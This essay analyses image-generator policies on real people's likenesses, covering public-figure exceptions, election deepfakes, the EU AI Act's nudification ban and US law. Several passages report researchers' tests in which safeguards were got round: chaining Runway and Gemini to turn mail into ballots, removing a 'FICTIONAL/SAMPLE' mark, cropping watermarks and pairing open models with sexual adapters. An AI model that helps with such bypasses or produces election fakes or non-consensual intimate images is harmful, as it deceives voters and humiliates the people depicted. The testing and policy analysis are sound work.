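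Lowering the threshold for nudity won't solve this, because a filter strict enough to catch Gomez's altered photo would also block ordinary beach and sports pictures. The generator has both the original photo and the edited one, so it can more reliably check whether the edit changed the person's body, clothing or pose, and require proof of that person's consent if it did. A liveness check could let users try on a dress in their own photos while preventing them from altering a stranger's red-carpet photo.

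A social network that receives only the finished picture would have to find the original before it could compare the two. For these images it will depend much more on complaints from the person depicted, who knows what she was wearing. Gomez could show her followers the real photo. Someone with a private account and no audience would have to convince a moderator that a picture of her in an ordinary dress is false, and she couldn't report it on a complaint form that covers only nudity.

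## Politicians and celebrities: exceptions for public figures

X's free-speech defense of Grok was weak because few of the altered pictures showed anyone with power. The same defense is much stronger when a user requests a picture of a president asleep at a summit. If such pictures required the president's consent, the president would decide which jokes people could make. Most services therefore allow some depictions of public figures without consent, but they differ on what a picture may show and whether the person can refuse.

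### Satire and fabricated evidence

Cartoonists have long mocked rulers without asking them, and image generators let people who can't draw do the same. Many of the results are plainly jokes. ABC News' *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race* described images of Donald Trump riding a cat while holding an assault rifle, and of Kamala Harris with a mustache and communist clothes. Politicians do this too. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI videos of an oafish JD Vance a year after signing a law against deceptive election deepfakes.

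Journalists and teachers also need some freedom to depict public figures without their permission. A history teacher may want a picture of two leaders at a meeting that no photographer attended, and if leaders could refuse, they would probably approve only flattering pictures.

The same freedom lets people fabricate evidence. In October 2026 a "Maui Sunset" photo appeared to show Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Jeffrey Epstein together. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no authentic version, and a detection tool identified the picture as made or edited with Google's AI. The picture has no obvious joke, and it would damage Obama only if viewers believed it.

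Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported that more than $137 million went into AI-generated ads for the 2026 US midterm elections, and that most of these ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. The amount spent doesn't show how many viewers were deceived, since viewers may recognize that a scene is invented. But Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, found that a conservative group's AI ads had skewed the words and positions of a Senate candidate in Texas.

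The effect on voters is less clear. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes realistic campaign ads as eroding voters' trust, but the existence of the ads doesn't prove that effect. CJR noted that deepfakes did not play a large role in the 2024 election.

Celebrities have a further complaint, because a famous face lends credibility to whatever it appears to recommend. A fake image of an actor promoting an investment can help defraud buyers as well as exploit the actor. (A later section covers commercial rights in a likeness.) Celebrities may object even when many people would agree with the message, as Scarlett Johansson did to a deepfake video condemning Kanye West. BGR recalled her objection when it criticized OpenAI's rules.

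### Why the exception should stop at intimate images

A clear label can correct a false picture of a senator taking a bribe, because the harm depends on people believing the picture is real. A label helps much less with an intimate image, because a fake nude can humiliate an actress even if every viewer knows it is fake. The people who share such images often don't care whether they are real.

The argument for the exception also fails for realistic nude images. People may depict a politician without permission because they need to be able to discuss how she uses power, and a realistic picture of her naked adds nothing to that discussion. An actress's public role is her work, so critics can mock her performances without depicting her naked.

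A broader exception would harm women the most. Nearly all of the most popular celebrity models on Civitai depicted women, and Hugging Face hosted adapters for making nudes of sitting members of Congress. If holding office removed a woman's protection against such pictures, some women would reasonably decide not to run.

A ban on realistic intimate images would still allow other sexual ridicule, which a defender of free speech could call one of the oldest forms of satire. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a magazine's mock advertisement in which a well-known preacher described having sex with his mother. The ban wouldn't cover that parody, because the joke was in the text and no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. Nor would it cover a crude drawing of a naked prime minister. A service may still refuse such a drawing as a matter of taste, but it shouldn't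 describe the refusal as protection against intimate images.

### What the companies allow

OpenAI used to block pictures of public figures. Greene and colleagues (2025) report that in the month before the 2024 US election, it rejected over 250,000 requests to depict the candidates on the two main tickets. It dropped this rule in March 2025, when it put a new image generator into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company would no longer block images of adults just because they were public figures, though those figures could opt out. It would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors.

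Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behavior, wrote in a blog post quoted by BGR that OpenAI didn't want to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'". So it let people decide for themselves by joining an opt-out list.

Six months later, OpenAI launched Sora with the opposite rule, requiring public figures to opt in by recording themselves. When CJR asked about the difference, the company pointed to the greater risk of deception from "hyperrealistic video and audio". That is a fair reason for more caution with video, since a copied voice can make someone appear to say things they never said. But still pictures aren't always safe either, as the Maui photo shows.

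An opt-out puts the work on the person depicted, who has to know that the list exists. It also protects people who don't need it. Jang's description doesn't distinguish between an actress and a head of government, so a president could apparently use the list to avoid being mocked. The list was also meant for people the model can already depict, but a user can upload a photo to create a picture of someone too obscure for the model to draw by name.

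The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how the rules worked in practice by asking six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at the scene of a protest. CJR published the results in October 2025. The table lists them next to each company's rule, or next to its tool's behavior where that is the better guide.

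| Service | Treatment of public figures | Result in the Tow Center's test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT images | Since March 2025, adults allowed unless they opt out | Depicted about half of the 15 |
| Sora (closed April 2026) | Blocked unless they opted in by recording themselves | Depicted nobody without a recording |
| Google's Gemini | Very restrictive until an October 2025 release | Depicted Biden, Trump, Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo, among others tested |
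| Meta AI | Few restrictions | Declined only Swift |
| xAI's Grok | Almost none in 2025; since January 2026, no edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing | Declined nobody |
| Midjourney | A 2024 rule against images for political campaigns | No result reported |

The test used one fairly harmless scene, so it doesn't show how the tools would have handled scenes of bribery or sex. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT refused about half of the adults, even though OpenAI's rule allowed them. Some may have opted out, or another filter may have blocked the protest scene. Users who get a refusal can't tell which reason applies, and voters can't tell whether a politician has opted out.

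Midjourney's rule depended on the picture's purpose, which is hard to enforce because a prompt describes the picture but usually doesn't include where it will appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) tested Midjourney and three other generators with 40 prompts about the 2024 election and got election disinformation in 41% of the tests.

Later tests suggest that Google's change was substantial. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked Gemini's Nano Banana Pro model to illustrate 30 false stories that had spread in October and November 2025. The model produced images for all 30 on the first attempt. The images had a visible watermark, but users could crop it out.

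### The Brennan Center's tests in spring and October 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, ran the same image prompts twice before the midterms of 3 November 2026, first in a study conducted between February and August and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes requests for fake images of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

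All six generators produced fake election material in the first round of testing. In October, only one company showed real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that two companies made convincing fakes easier to create and the others changed little.

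| Generator | Spring | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons |
| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Little change |

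Ahmed gives examples of what each tool did rather than a numerical score for each company. The examples are good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but they don't show how often, because a tool that failed on one prompt out of ten and a tool that failed on nine would both have "produced fakes".

The examples still help show where a rule fails. In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a plain copy of a fake Homeland Security memo. It offered to add a mark reading "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" and then refused to remove it. The faster version removed the mark on request. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused outright.

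Runway, a video and image generator, responded to a prompt about ballot tampering by making the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did. Drawing a cartoon instead of a photo has a similar weakness, since another tool might turn the cartoon into a photo. But the user would have to redo most of the work, whereas replacing a few envelopes is a small edit.

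Ahmed also quotes a reply from Grok during the tests: "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Chatbots can be wrong about their own rules, so this is weak evidence of xAI's policy, but Ahmed is right that companies should write a rule against election disinformation.

None of the scenes Ahmed describes depends on a named politician's face, so ChatGPT's improvement on ballots and memos is weak evidence of how it treats candidates. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both findings can be true, because a filter may catch a request about ballot fraud but miss one for an embarrassing scene with a real candidate. The second request is the more serious one to miss for the person depicted.

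The Brennan Center's researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most got it wrong, even with pictures they had made. They still failed after a California law began requiring companies to record the origin of generated images and offer free detection tools. Specialized tools can do better. In September 2026, Lead Stories used an invisible watermark to trace a fake picture of Caitlyn Jenner to OpenAI's tools. Such checks help fact-checkers, but people scrolling past a picture are unlikely to run them.

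### Kohls v. Bonta

American states have tried to ban deceptive election deepfakes, and the leading case shows how difficult that is. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", made a parody of a Harris campaign ad with an AI imitation of her voice. In September 2024 he sued over a new California law, AB 2839.

JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024) explains that the California law prohibited people from maliciously distributing "materially deceptive content" about elections in the 120 days before a vote and, in some cases, for 60 days afterward. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages, according to the ruling reprinted in HLLI's *California Law Restricting “Materially Deceptive” Election-Related Deepfakes Violates First Amendment*. HLLI's lawyers worked on the winning side. Satirists could avoid liability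 by labeling their work.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's deepfake law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). In August 2025 he struck it down, finding that it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025). For example, the law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones.

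Under the First Amendment, a law that discriminates in this way usually survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that honest elections were a compelling interest, but California had less restrictive options, such as answering a fake with the truth. The exemption for labeled satire did not save the law, because it forced satirists to add words they didn't want. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) summarizes the objection in its title.

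The ruling builds on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court overturned a ban on lying about military honors, so a statement doesn't lose its protection just because it is false. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that lower courts had also struck down bans on campaign lies, but that some might decide "it's different when it's a deepfake". One reason to treat deepfakes differently is that a realistic video of a senator taking a bribe looks like proof, while listeners can doubt a speech that makes the same accusation.

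In remarks that Belanger reported after the 2024 decision, First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff argued that government regulation was not an appropriate answer to any problem deepfakes might cause. The case doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because Mendez was judging a wide law that let any recipient sue, and other courts don't have to follow a district judge. A law limited to fake notices about when and where to vote would raise different questions.

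Earlier that August, Mendez had ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). That decision is a weaker guide on free speech because, according to Legal Newsline, it did not resolve the First Amendment arguments and applied only to X and Rumble.

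Neither ruling requires a company to generate images of politicians. The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies, so OpenAI may refuse to make a parody that California could not punish. This makes the companies' own rules more important, because those rules determine what most people can make and no court will review a refusal.

### Four hard cases

Courts have defined public figures, but for other kinds of disputes. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a libel case, the US Supreme Court distinguished people with general fame from those who join a particular public controversy and become public figures only for that issue. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights weighed both how well known a person was and whether the published photos contributed to a debate of general interest. Both courts considered the subject of the publication as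 well as the person.

A generator is more likely to rely on whether it recognizes a person than on whether that person has a public role, as a later section explains. Recognition is a poor test of a public role. In the Tow Center's test, Grok and Meta AI both drew someone who didn't look like Zohran Mamdani when they tried to depict him, though he was a leading candidate for mayor of New York. A model may accurately draw a retired child actor who no longer has a public role.

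Suppose a local councillor votes to raise parking charges, and a resident uploads the councillor's official portrait and asks for a picture of her as a queen on a throne of parking tickets. The service should allow this because she holds public office and the joke is about her vote. But the model wasn't trained on images of her, and a service that protects every unfamiliar face would refuse, which would let users mock presidents but not local politicians. The service could instead ask the user what office she holds and draw the scene as a cartoon.

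An image generator should refuse to make a realistic picture of a lesser-known public figure accepting an envelope of cash. Such a picture could harm her more than a similar one would harm a president, because a president has a press office and hundreds of reporters checking the story.

A man filmed by a stranger while shouting at an airport clerk has a weaker connection to public life than a politician or celebrity. Twenty million people may see the video, but he holds no power and did not seek an audience. American libel law has a useful principle, from *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), that people accused of defamation can't make someone a public figure through their own publicity. A service should treat him as a private person and require his consent for any realistic picture. A cartoon of the airport scene might be acceptable while people are discussing it, but is hard to justify five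 years later. A cartoon that puts him in a new scene at his home would not be acceptable.

A celebrity's child has usually not chosen public life, and the parent's fame gives the public no reason to depict the child, so services should apply the same rules as for any other child. A 16-year-old who campaigns on climate policy and addresses parliaments is a harder case. People should be able to criticize her arguments, and a mild cartoon may be a fair way to do it. OpenAI's 2025 rule against photorealistic images of public figures who are minors seems right even for her, because her critics lose little by using a drawing and she is less able than an adult to deal with a convincing fake. Once she is an adult, services should treat her according to her own public role.

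The last case is an adapter that a comedian trains on an actor to parody the actor's films. A finished sketch may deserve the exception because viewers can see what it mocks. But the adapter can also be used to make other pictures of the actor, so a host should not publish it just because it is labeled a parody. A service could keep the adapter on its own servers and check each picture the comedian makes, or have the comedian supply a reference photo for each scene. This restricts comedians who prefer to work at home, but they can still publish the sketch.

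In all four cases, the service makes the first decision, usually in seconds and without hearing from the person depicted. Jang had good reason to doubt that a company's staff should rank people by importance. With an opt-out list, though, they still have to, because someone must decide whether a sitting president may use it. A better rule would let office-holders block realistic fakes of themselves but not cartoons about how they do their jobs. The service should publish that rule and let both the user and the person depicted appeal to a human reviewer. The councillor could then challenge the picture with the envelope, and the resident could challenge a refusal to draw the throne.

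## The European Union's ban on intimate images made without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, whether those people are public figures or private individuals. OpenAI could drop its block on public figures because the block was only company policy, but companies have no such choice about this ban in the EU.

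Article 5 of the 2024 AI Act lists the practices that the Act bans outright. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, added two more, though it mostly delays or simplifies other duties. According to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, the idea came from members of the European Parliament, and Grok's images in January publicized the problem more than the small nudification apps ever had.

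The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official articles, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* contains the recitals, which are numbered explanations of the lawmakers' reasons. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, and much of the detail of this ban appears only in recital 12.

### What the ban covers

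The main addition, point (ba) of Article 5(1), covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent.

The article and recitals don't specify who must be able to identify the person. A test based on fame would exclude nearly everyone, since AI Forensics recognized few of the people in the requests it recorded. EU data protection law counts people as identifiable even if others can identify them only indirectly. If the ban is read the same way, it would protect a student whose face only her classmates know. Under recital 12, the picture doesn't have to match her appearance exactly, so an approximate nude with her name attached would probably count, though a picture of an invented person would not.

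In Recital 12, "realistic" describes the face, voice or body, not the scene. The ban therefore covers a photographic nude of a minister riding a dragon. The recital excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body", so the ban doesn't cover a crude drawing of a naked prime minister.

The intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Recital 12 expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these. Many of the pictures that made Grok notorious showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the ban would not cover most of those. The recital does not mention transparent fabric, which is a borderline case.

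Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and given "for that generation or manipulation". A woman who once sent her partner a nude photo has not agreed to an AI-generated one, and someone who approved one generated nude has not approved the next. The person depicted must know what the system will make. Her agreement doesn't count if her partner or employer pressured her into it, and nobody may infer it from her silence or from revealing pictures she posts. The usual checkbox is not enough because the user ticks it, not the person depicted.

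Each new picture needs its own consent, so a person who agreed to an adapter of her likeness can still refuse future pictures, even if someone already holds the adapter. Article 5 doesn't explain how the rule applies to the dead, who can't consent but may no longer legally count as identifiable persons.

The new paragraph 1b exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts already shown nor change the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 gives a new background, a text heading and better contrast as examples. The exemption lets people retouch existing pictures, but read literally, it would also cover face swaps, one of the oldest kinds of deepfake. When software puts a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic video, the body is no more exposed than before and the sexual activity is the same. A better reading is that the swap generates new material of the colleague,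 who was not in the original video. The recital supports this by describing the exempt edits as "mere enhancement".

The second addition, point (bb), bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it. It has no consent condition. Its only exception is for conduct that national law allows, such as police work. Recital 13 also allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. No recital allows the same for tests involving adults, but testers can avoid the problem by using invented faces, as AI Forensics did, or consenting volunteers.

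### Two ways for a provider to break the law

The AI Act gives different duties to the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Under the new paragraph 1a, a provider violates the ban in either of two situations.

One test is whether the system is intended to produce the prohibited material. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act determines a system's purpose from what the provider has specified in instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documents. A provider that advertises its app with "undress any girl" has specified such a purpose. If this were the only test, the provider could avoid the ban by calling the same app a fashion tool.

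In the other situation, a provider is liable if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user features. The outcome must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification".

The requirement that a result be "reproducible" protects a provider whose system produces one strange result that nobody can repeat. It is unclear how often a result must recur. AI Forensics' tests of leading editing models on Hugging Face are strong evidence that a prohibited result was foreseeable, but an authority would want to repeat each request before calling the result reproducible.

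The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, accounting for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A company that launched with good filters could therefore violate the ban later by ignoring complaints.

### Which safeguards are enough

Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards but doesn't require every provider to use all of them. Most of these safeguards work only while the provider runs the system.

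| Safeguard in recital 12 | Where it acts | After users download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Training of the base model | Remains, but further training can restore what the developer removed |
| Refusal training | Training of the base model | Remains, but further training can weaken it |
| Safe prompt design and prompt guardrails | Prompt | Users can remove them |
| Output controls, content classification and filtering | Output | Users can remove them |
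| Usage restrictions | Terms of use and accounts | License terms remain, but the developer can't see violations |
| Abuse detection | Requests and accounts | Lost |
| Notice and action, meaning a way to report abuse and get a response | After a complaint | The developer can change later versions but not existing copies |

According to the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably "prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material being generated. The binding article uses "reliably prevent", which is harder to satisfy than "sufficiently reduce". The two are compatible if "reliably" means that failures are rare, but neither text gives a permitted failure rate. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may be inadequate two years later, even if it works as well as before.

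A provider must also prepare for foreseeable attempts to get around its safeguards, unless they involve significant technical modification. Koever notes that users can circumvent even the blocks that OpenAI and Google place on requests for nude images of a person. One clever bypass would not make ChatGPT illegal, but OpenAI's case would be much weaker if a bypass became widely known and the company did nothing.

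The corrective measures have to be reasonable for the particular system, and recital 12 mentions open-source release as a relevant difference between systems. The developer of a downloadable model can't track misuse or block accounts, and the recital seems to allow for this.

The ban also allows systems meant to make intimate images with consent, for example for adult performers. Under Recital 12, providers of such systems should distribute them in a way that enables "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person depicted. A recorded statement matched to the photos comes closest to meeting this standard among the designs compared in the section on Sora, provided that the statement names the picture or kind of picture the person agreed to.

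### Four systems under the test

A nudification app is the simplest case. Its advertising usually shows that it is meant to make intimate images of people without their consent, and if it doesn't, that outcome is still plainly foreseeable. A checkbox that reads "I have permission" won't protect the provider from the ban. The app could become lawful by requiring users to prove that the photo shows them and to consent to the generated image, but it would probably lose most of its customers.

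A general chatbot with filters has many other purposes, so its provider's liability depends on its safeguards. After what happened with Grok, no company can plausibly argue that it couldn't foresee requests to undress people. A service that checks the prompt, the photo and the result, and fixes known failures, is probably within the law even if some prohibited images get through. Grok's safeguards in early January would almost certainly have been inadequate, since users could get such images with plain requests.

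An open base model is harder to judge because Article 5's prohibitions apply to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system. Weights become part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to prohibited systems, but that it isn't obvious whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. A developer who publishes weights together with a ready-made program for running them has a weaker argument that the ban doesn't apply.

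A developer may remove nude pictures from the training data, leaving a model that can't generate a convincing nude until a user adds a sexual adapter. The developer's liability may then depend on whether adding the adapter is a "significant technical modification". Training an adapter takes some skill, but loading one that somebody else made may take a minute. If loading an adapter is not significant, the developer is responsible for images that depend on strangers' files. If it is significant, a developer could avoid responsibility even when it publishes a model knowing that everyone will combine it with the same popular adapter. The developer's responsibility should depend on whether the model makes intimate images as released, because the developer can test and change that.

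Koever reports that under the new rules, an open model becomes a separate system when someone removes its safeguards, and that person is liable for it. Neither the amended Article 5 nor recitals 10 to 16 contbe such a rule. The reported rule closely resembles a proposal in *Addition to the AI Act*, an April brief for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies and campaigns on automated decisions (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). The result may often be the same without such a rule, because someone who puts a modified system on the market under their own name is ordinarily its provider.

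The legal position is clearer for someone who builds a Hugging Face Space than for the developer of the weights. A Space is a working tool, so it counts as a system, and an image-editing Space that undresses people on request, with no filter, seems to fail the test. Hugging Face's position is less certain because it supplies the computers but usually does not write the tool.

The last case combines two adapters made by different people. One reproduces a named actress and can make ordinary portraits. The other adds sexual content to pictures of anyone but does not itself depict a particular person. Together they produce images that the law prohibits. Maiberg followed groups that combined files from Civitai in this way.

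A website that lets visitors load both adapters and generate pictures on its servers is offering a system, and the outcome is foreseeable. It therefore needs safeguards, such as refusing to run a sexual adapter with any adapter of a real person. Someone who merges the two adapters into one model and offers it through an app called "nude" followed by the actress's name has also shown its intended purpose.

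If the user downloads both files and combines them at home, there may be no liable provider. Alexandersson regards a developer who makes an adapter for undressing people as a provider, which is sensible where the purpose is explicit. But an adapter is only a component, and the maker of the actress's adapter can point to its harmless uses. Under the AI Act, supply on the market must also be part of a commercial activity, even if the product is free, so a hobbyist who uploads a file anonymously may not be covered.

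### The person who makes the picture

The ban on use applies only to a deployer who uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Under Recital 12, the ban covers people who misuse a lawful system or bypass its filters. It does not cover accidental generation or lawful uses of an unsafe system, so someone who restores a wedding photo in a Space without filters has not broken the law.

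The ban probably doesn't apply to private individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Alexandersson, however, writes that it does. A photographer who makes fake nudes of a client for sale is a deployer, but a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate on his own laptop probably isn't, even though he is the one who harms her. Posting the picture publicly might take it beyond personal activity, but the new provisions don't settle that.

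The teenager may still have committed a crime. According to Recital 15, the same conduct can also violate criminal law, but states must not punish someone twice for it. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalize manipulating sexual material to show a person and then making it public without their consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. A picture he never shares may fall outside both that directive and the AI Act, so whether he is liable for making it can depend on the country.

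The ban therefore works mainly by making the tools harder to get. This approach makes sense because one app can serve a million users, but it does little to stop someone who already has a copy of the tools.

### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. People and organizations can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

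The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both, with some exceptions. The Commission also has authority over systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Grok appears to qualify on both grounds. The AI Act's ban applies whether or not anyone publishes the picture, so it also covers Grok's separate app and website, which fell outside the Digital Services Act.

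A national authority would usually supervise a small nudification company that uses somebody else's model. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. According to Koever, it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI Act work, which includes much more than enforcing this ban.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification site with €2 million would face at most €140,000. The reduced limit makes more sense for an honest start-up that misjudged its filters than for a small company whose whole business is the prohibited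 act. An authority would need to stop that company's service as well as fine it.

Regulators may have more trouble finding such companies than fining them. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* on 2 December that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online and that millions of people in the EU still visited them. Most of the biggest sites were accessible in at least two EU countries. The first day is too early to judge enforcement, but many operators had not withdrawn voluntarily by then.

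The Commission also used the Digital Services Act that day to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent these apps from spreading. This may achieve more than pursuing each operator, because a site removed from search results and app stores loses many of its customers even if nobody can find its owner.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, would go further by requiring payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

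Those links varied widely. The researchers found sexual fakes of eight members, all women, that were still online. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait or biography. Others appeared only in old search records, some of which may never have led to a picture. The study is therefore better evidence of how widely these sites use politicians' names than of how many fakes exist. The gateway pages are a gap in the ban because they help someone make the image but contain no AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

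The law may soon become clearer. On 2 December, the Commission published draft guidelines on the ban, and it will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

### Objections from civil liberties groups

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organizations, urged Parliament in June to reject the whole law. The signatories included AlgorithmWatch and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. They accepted that intimate images made without consent cause severe harm, but most of their paper concerns the parts of the Omnibus that delay or weaken other protections. AlgorithmWatch had strongly supported a ban in its April brief, so it probably signed because it opposed the package, not because it had changed its mind about the ban.

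EDRi's complaint about procedure is fair. The AI Act already had a yearly review for proposing new prohibitions, but legislators put this one into a bill meant to simplify the rules. A proper consultation might have caught the awkward wording on face swaps. But the review would probably have taken longer, and more people would have been exposed to these tools in the meantime.

The paper also warns that vague ideas of intimacy could harm sex workers, sexual health information, research and consensual adult expression. The legislators respond in Recital 14, where they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but consider it justified because it protects other people's rights and is narrow. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, only edits that increase nudity or explicitness, and only material made without consent.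 Companies whose systems have other purposes need only reasonable safeguards.

That is a good answer to the objection that the law itself forbids too much. A diagram in a sex education lesson shows no identifiable person, and a performer may consent to a generated scene. The same answer largely meets EDRi's demand that a provider not be liable merely because someone could jailbreak, adapt or misuse a general-purpose system.

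Even with recital 14, companies may still block more than the law requires. A company risks a large fine for producing an intimate image of someone who didn't consent, but faces no penalty under the ban for refusing someone who did. Checking consent costs money, so most general services will probably refuse every nude edit of a real person. A woman who wants to see how reconstructive surgery might change her body would then be wrongly refused, although recital 12 expressly allows for medical uses with consent. This is acceptable for a general chatbot if specialist services can verify consent and remain available, but it would be a serious problem if app stores and payment companies refused to deal with those services too.

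EDRi also argues that the law's focus on identifiable people and body parts misses the real issue, which is consent. But only a real person can consent, and if the law didn't require an identifiable person, the ban could extend to invented adults, whom AlgorithmWatch's brief asked legislators to exclude. EDRi's criticism of the focus on body parts is stronger, because a woman may object just as much to an image of her fully dressed in a sexual pose.

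Another gap is that EU companies can develop and export systems they are banned from selling in the EU. EDRi makes this point about prohibited AI in general, and it seems to apply to nudification apps too.

### Likenesses outside the ban

The ban covers only likenesses that are intimate or sexually explicit. It would not stop a fake video of a former partner drunk at work, a fake endorsement by an actor, or a realistic picture of a councillor taking a bribe. It also would not cover the actress whose pose someone altered while leaving her dressed, or a Muslim woman whose hijab someone removed. Article 5 does not stop a site from publishing an adapter of a private person without asking her.

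Other parts of the AI Act require providers to put machine-readable marks on generated images and deployers to disclose deepfakes. Since 2 December, the marking requirement has also applied to generators that were on the EU market before August 2026. These duties can help a viewer discover that a scene is false, but they don't give the person shown a right to refuse.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for a much broader rule requiring image and video editors to obtain consent from every real person depicted, except in art and satire. That rule would have covered the drunk former partner, but it could also have applied to harmless edits of group photos. Legislators did not include it in Article 5. Recital 16 instead leaves in place the rights national law gives people over their image, privacy and dignity, and those rights vary by country.

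## Laws in the United States, Britain and Denmark

The EU's ban leaves out most non-sexual uses of a likeness, and countries outside the EU have written their own rules. Their laws apply at four points: when someone publishes an image, makes it, supplies the tool, or uses a person's likeness at all. A law that applies early can stop an image before it spreads, but it also covers more people who have done little harm.

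US federal law mostly applies only once an image is published. England and Wales also punish people who make an intimate image in private or supply a tool for making one. Denmark's government has proposed giving people a right over realistic imitations of themselves, whether or not they are intimate.

### Publishing an intimate image

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. They make it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, even if the image is fabricated. The Congressional Research Service's report *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists seven offenses, four for publishing and three for threatening to publish.

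The person depicted doesn't have to be famous. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under the Act, a face, a likeness or another distinguishing feature such as a unique birthmark is enough to make someone identifiable.

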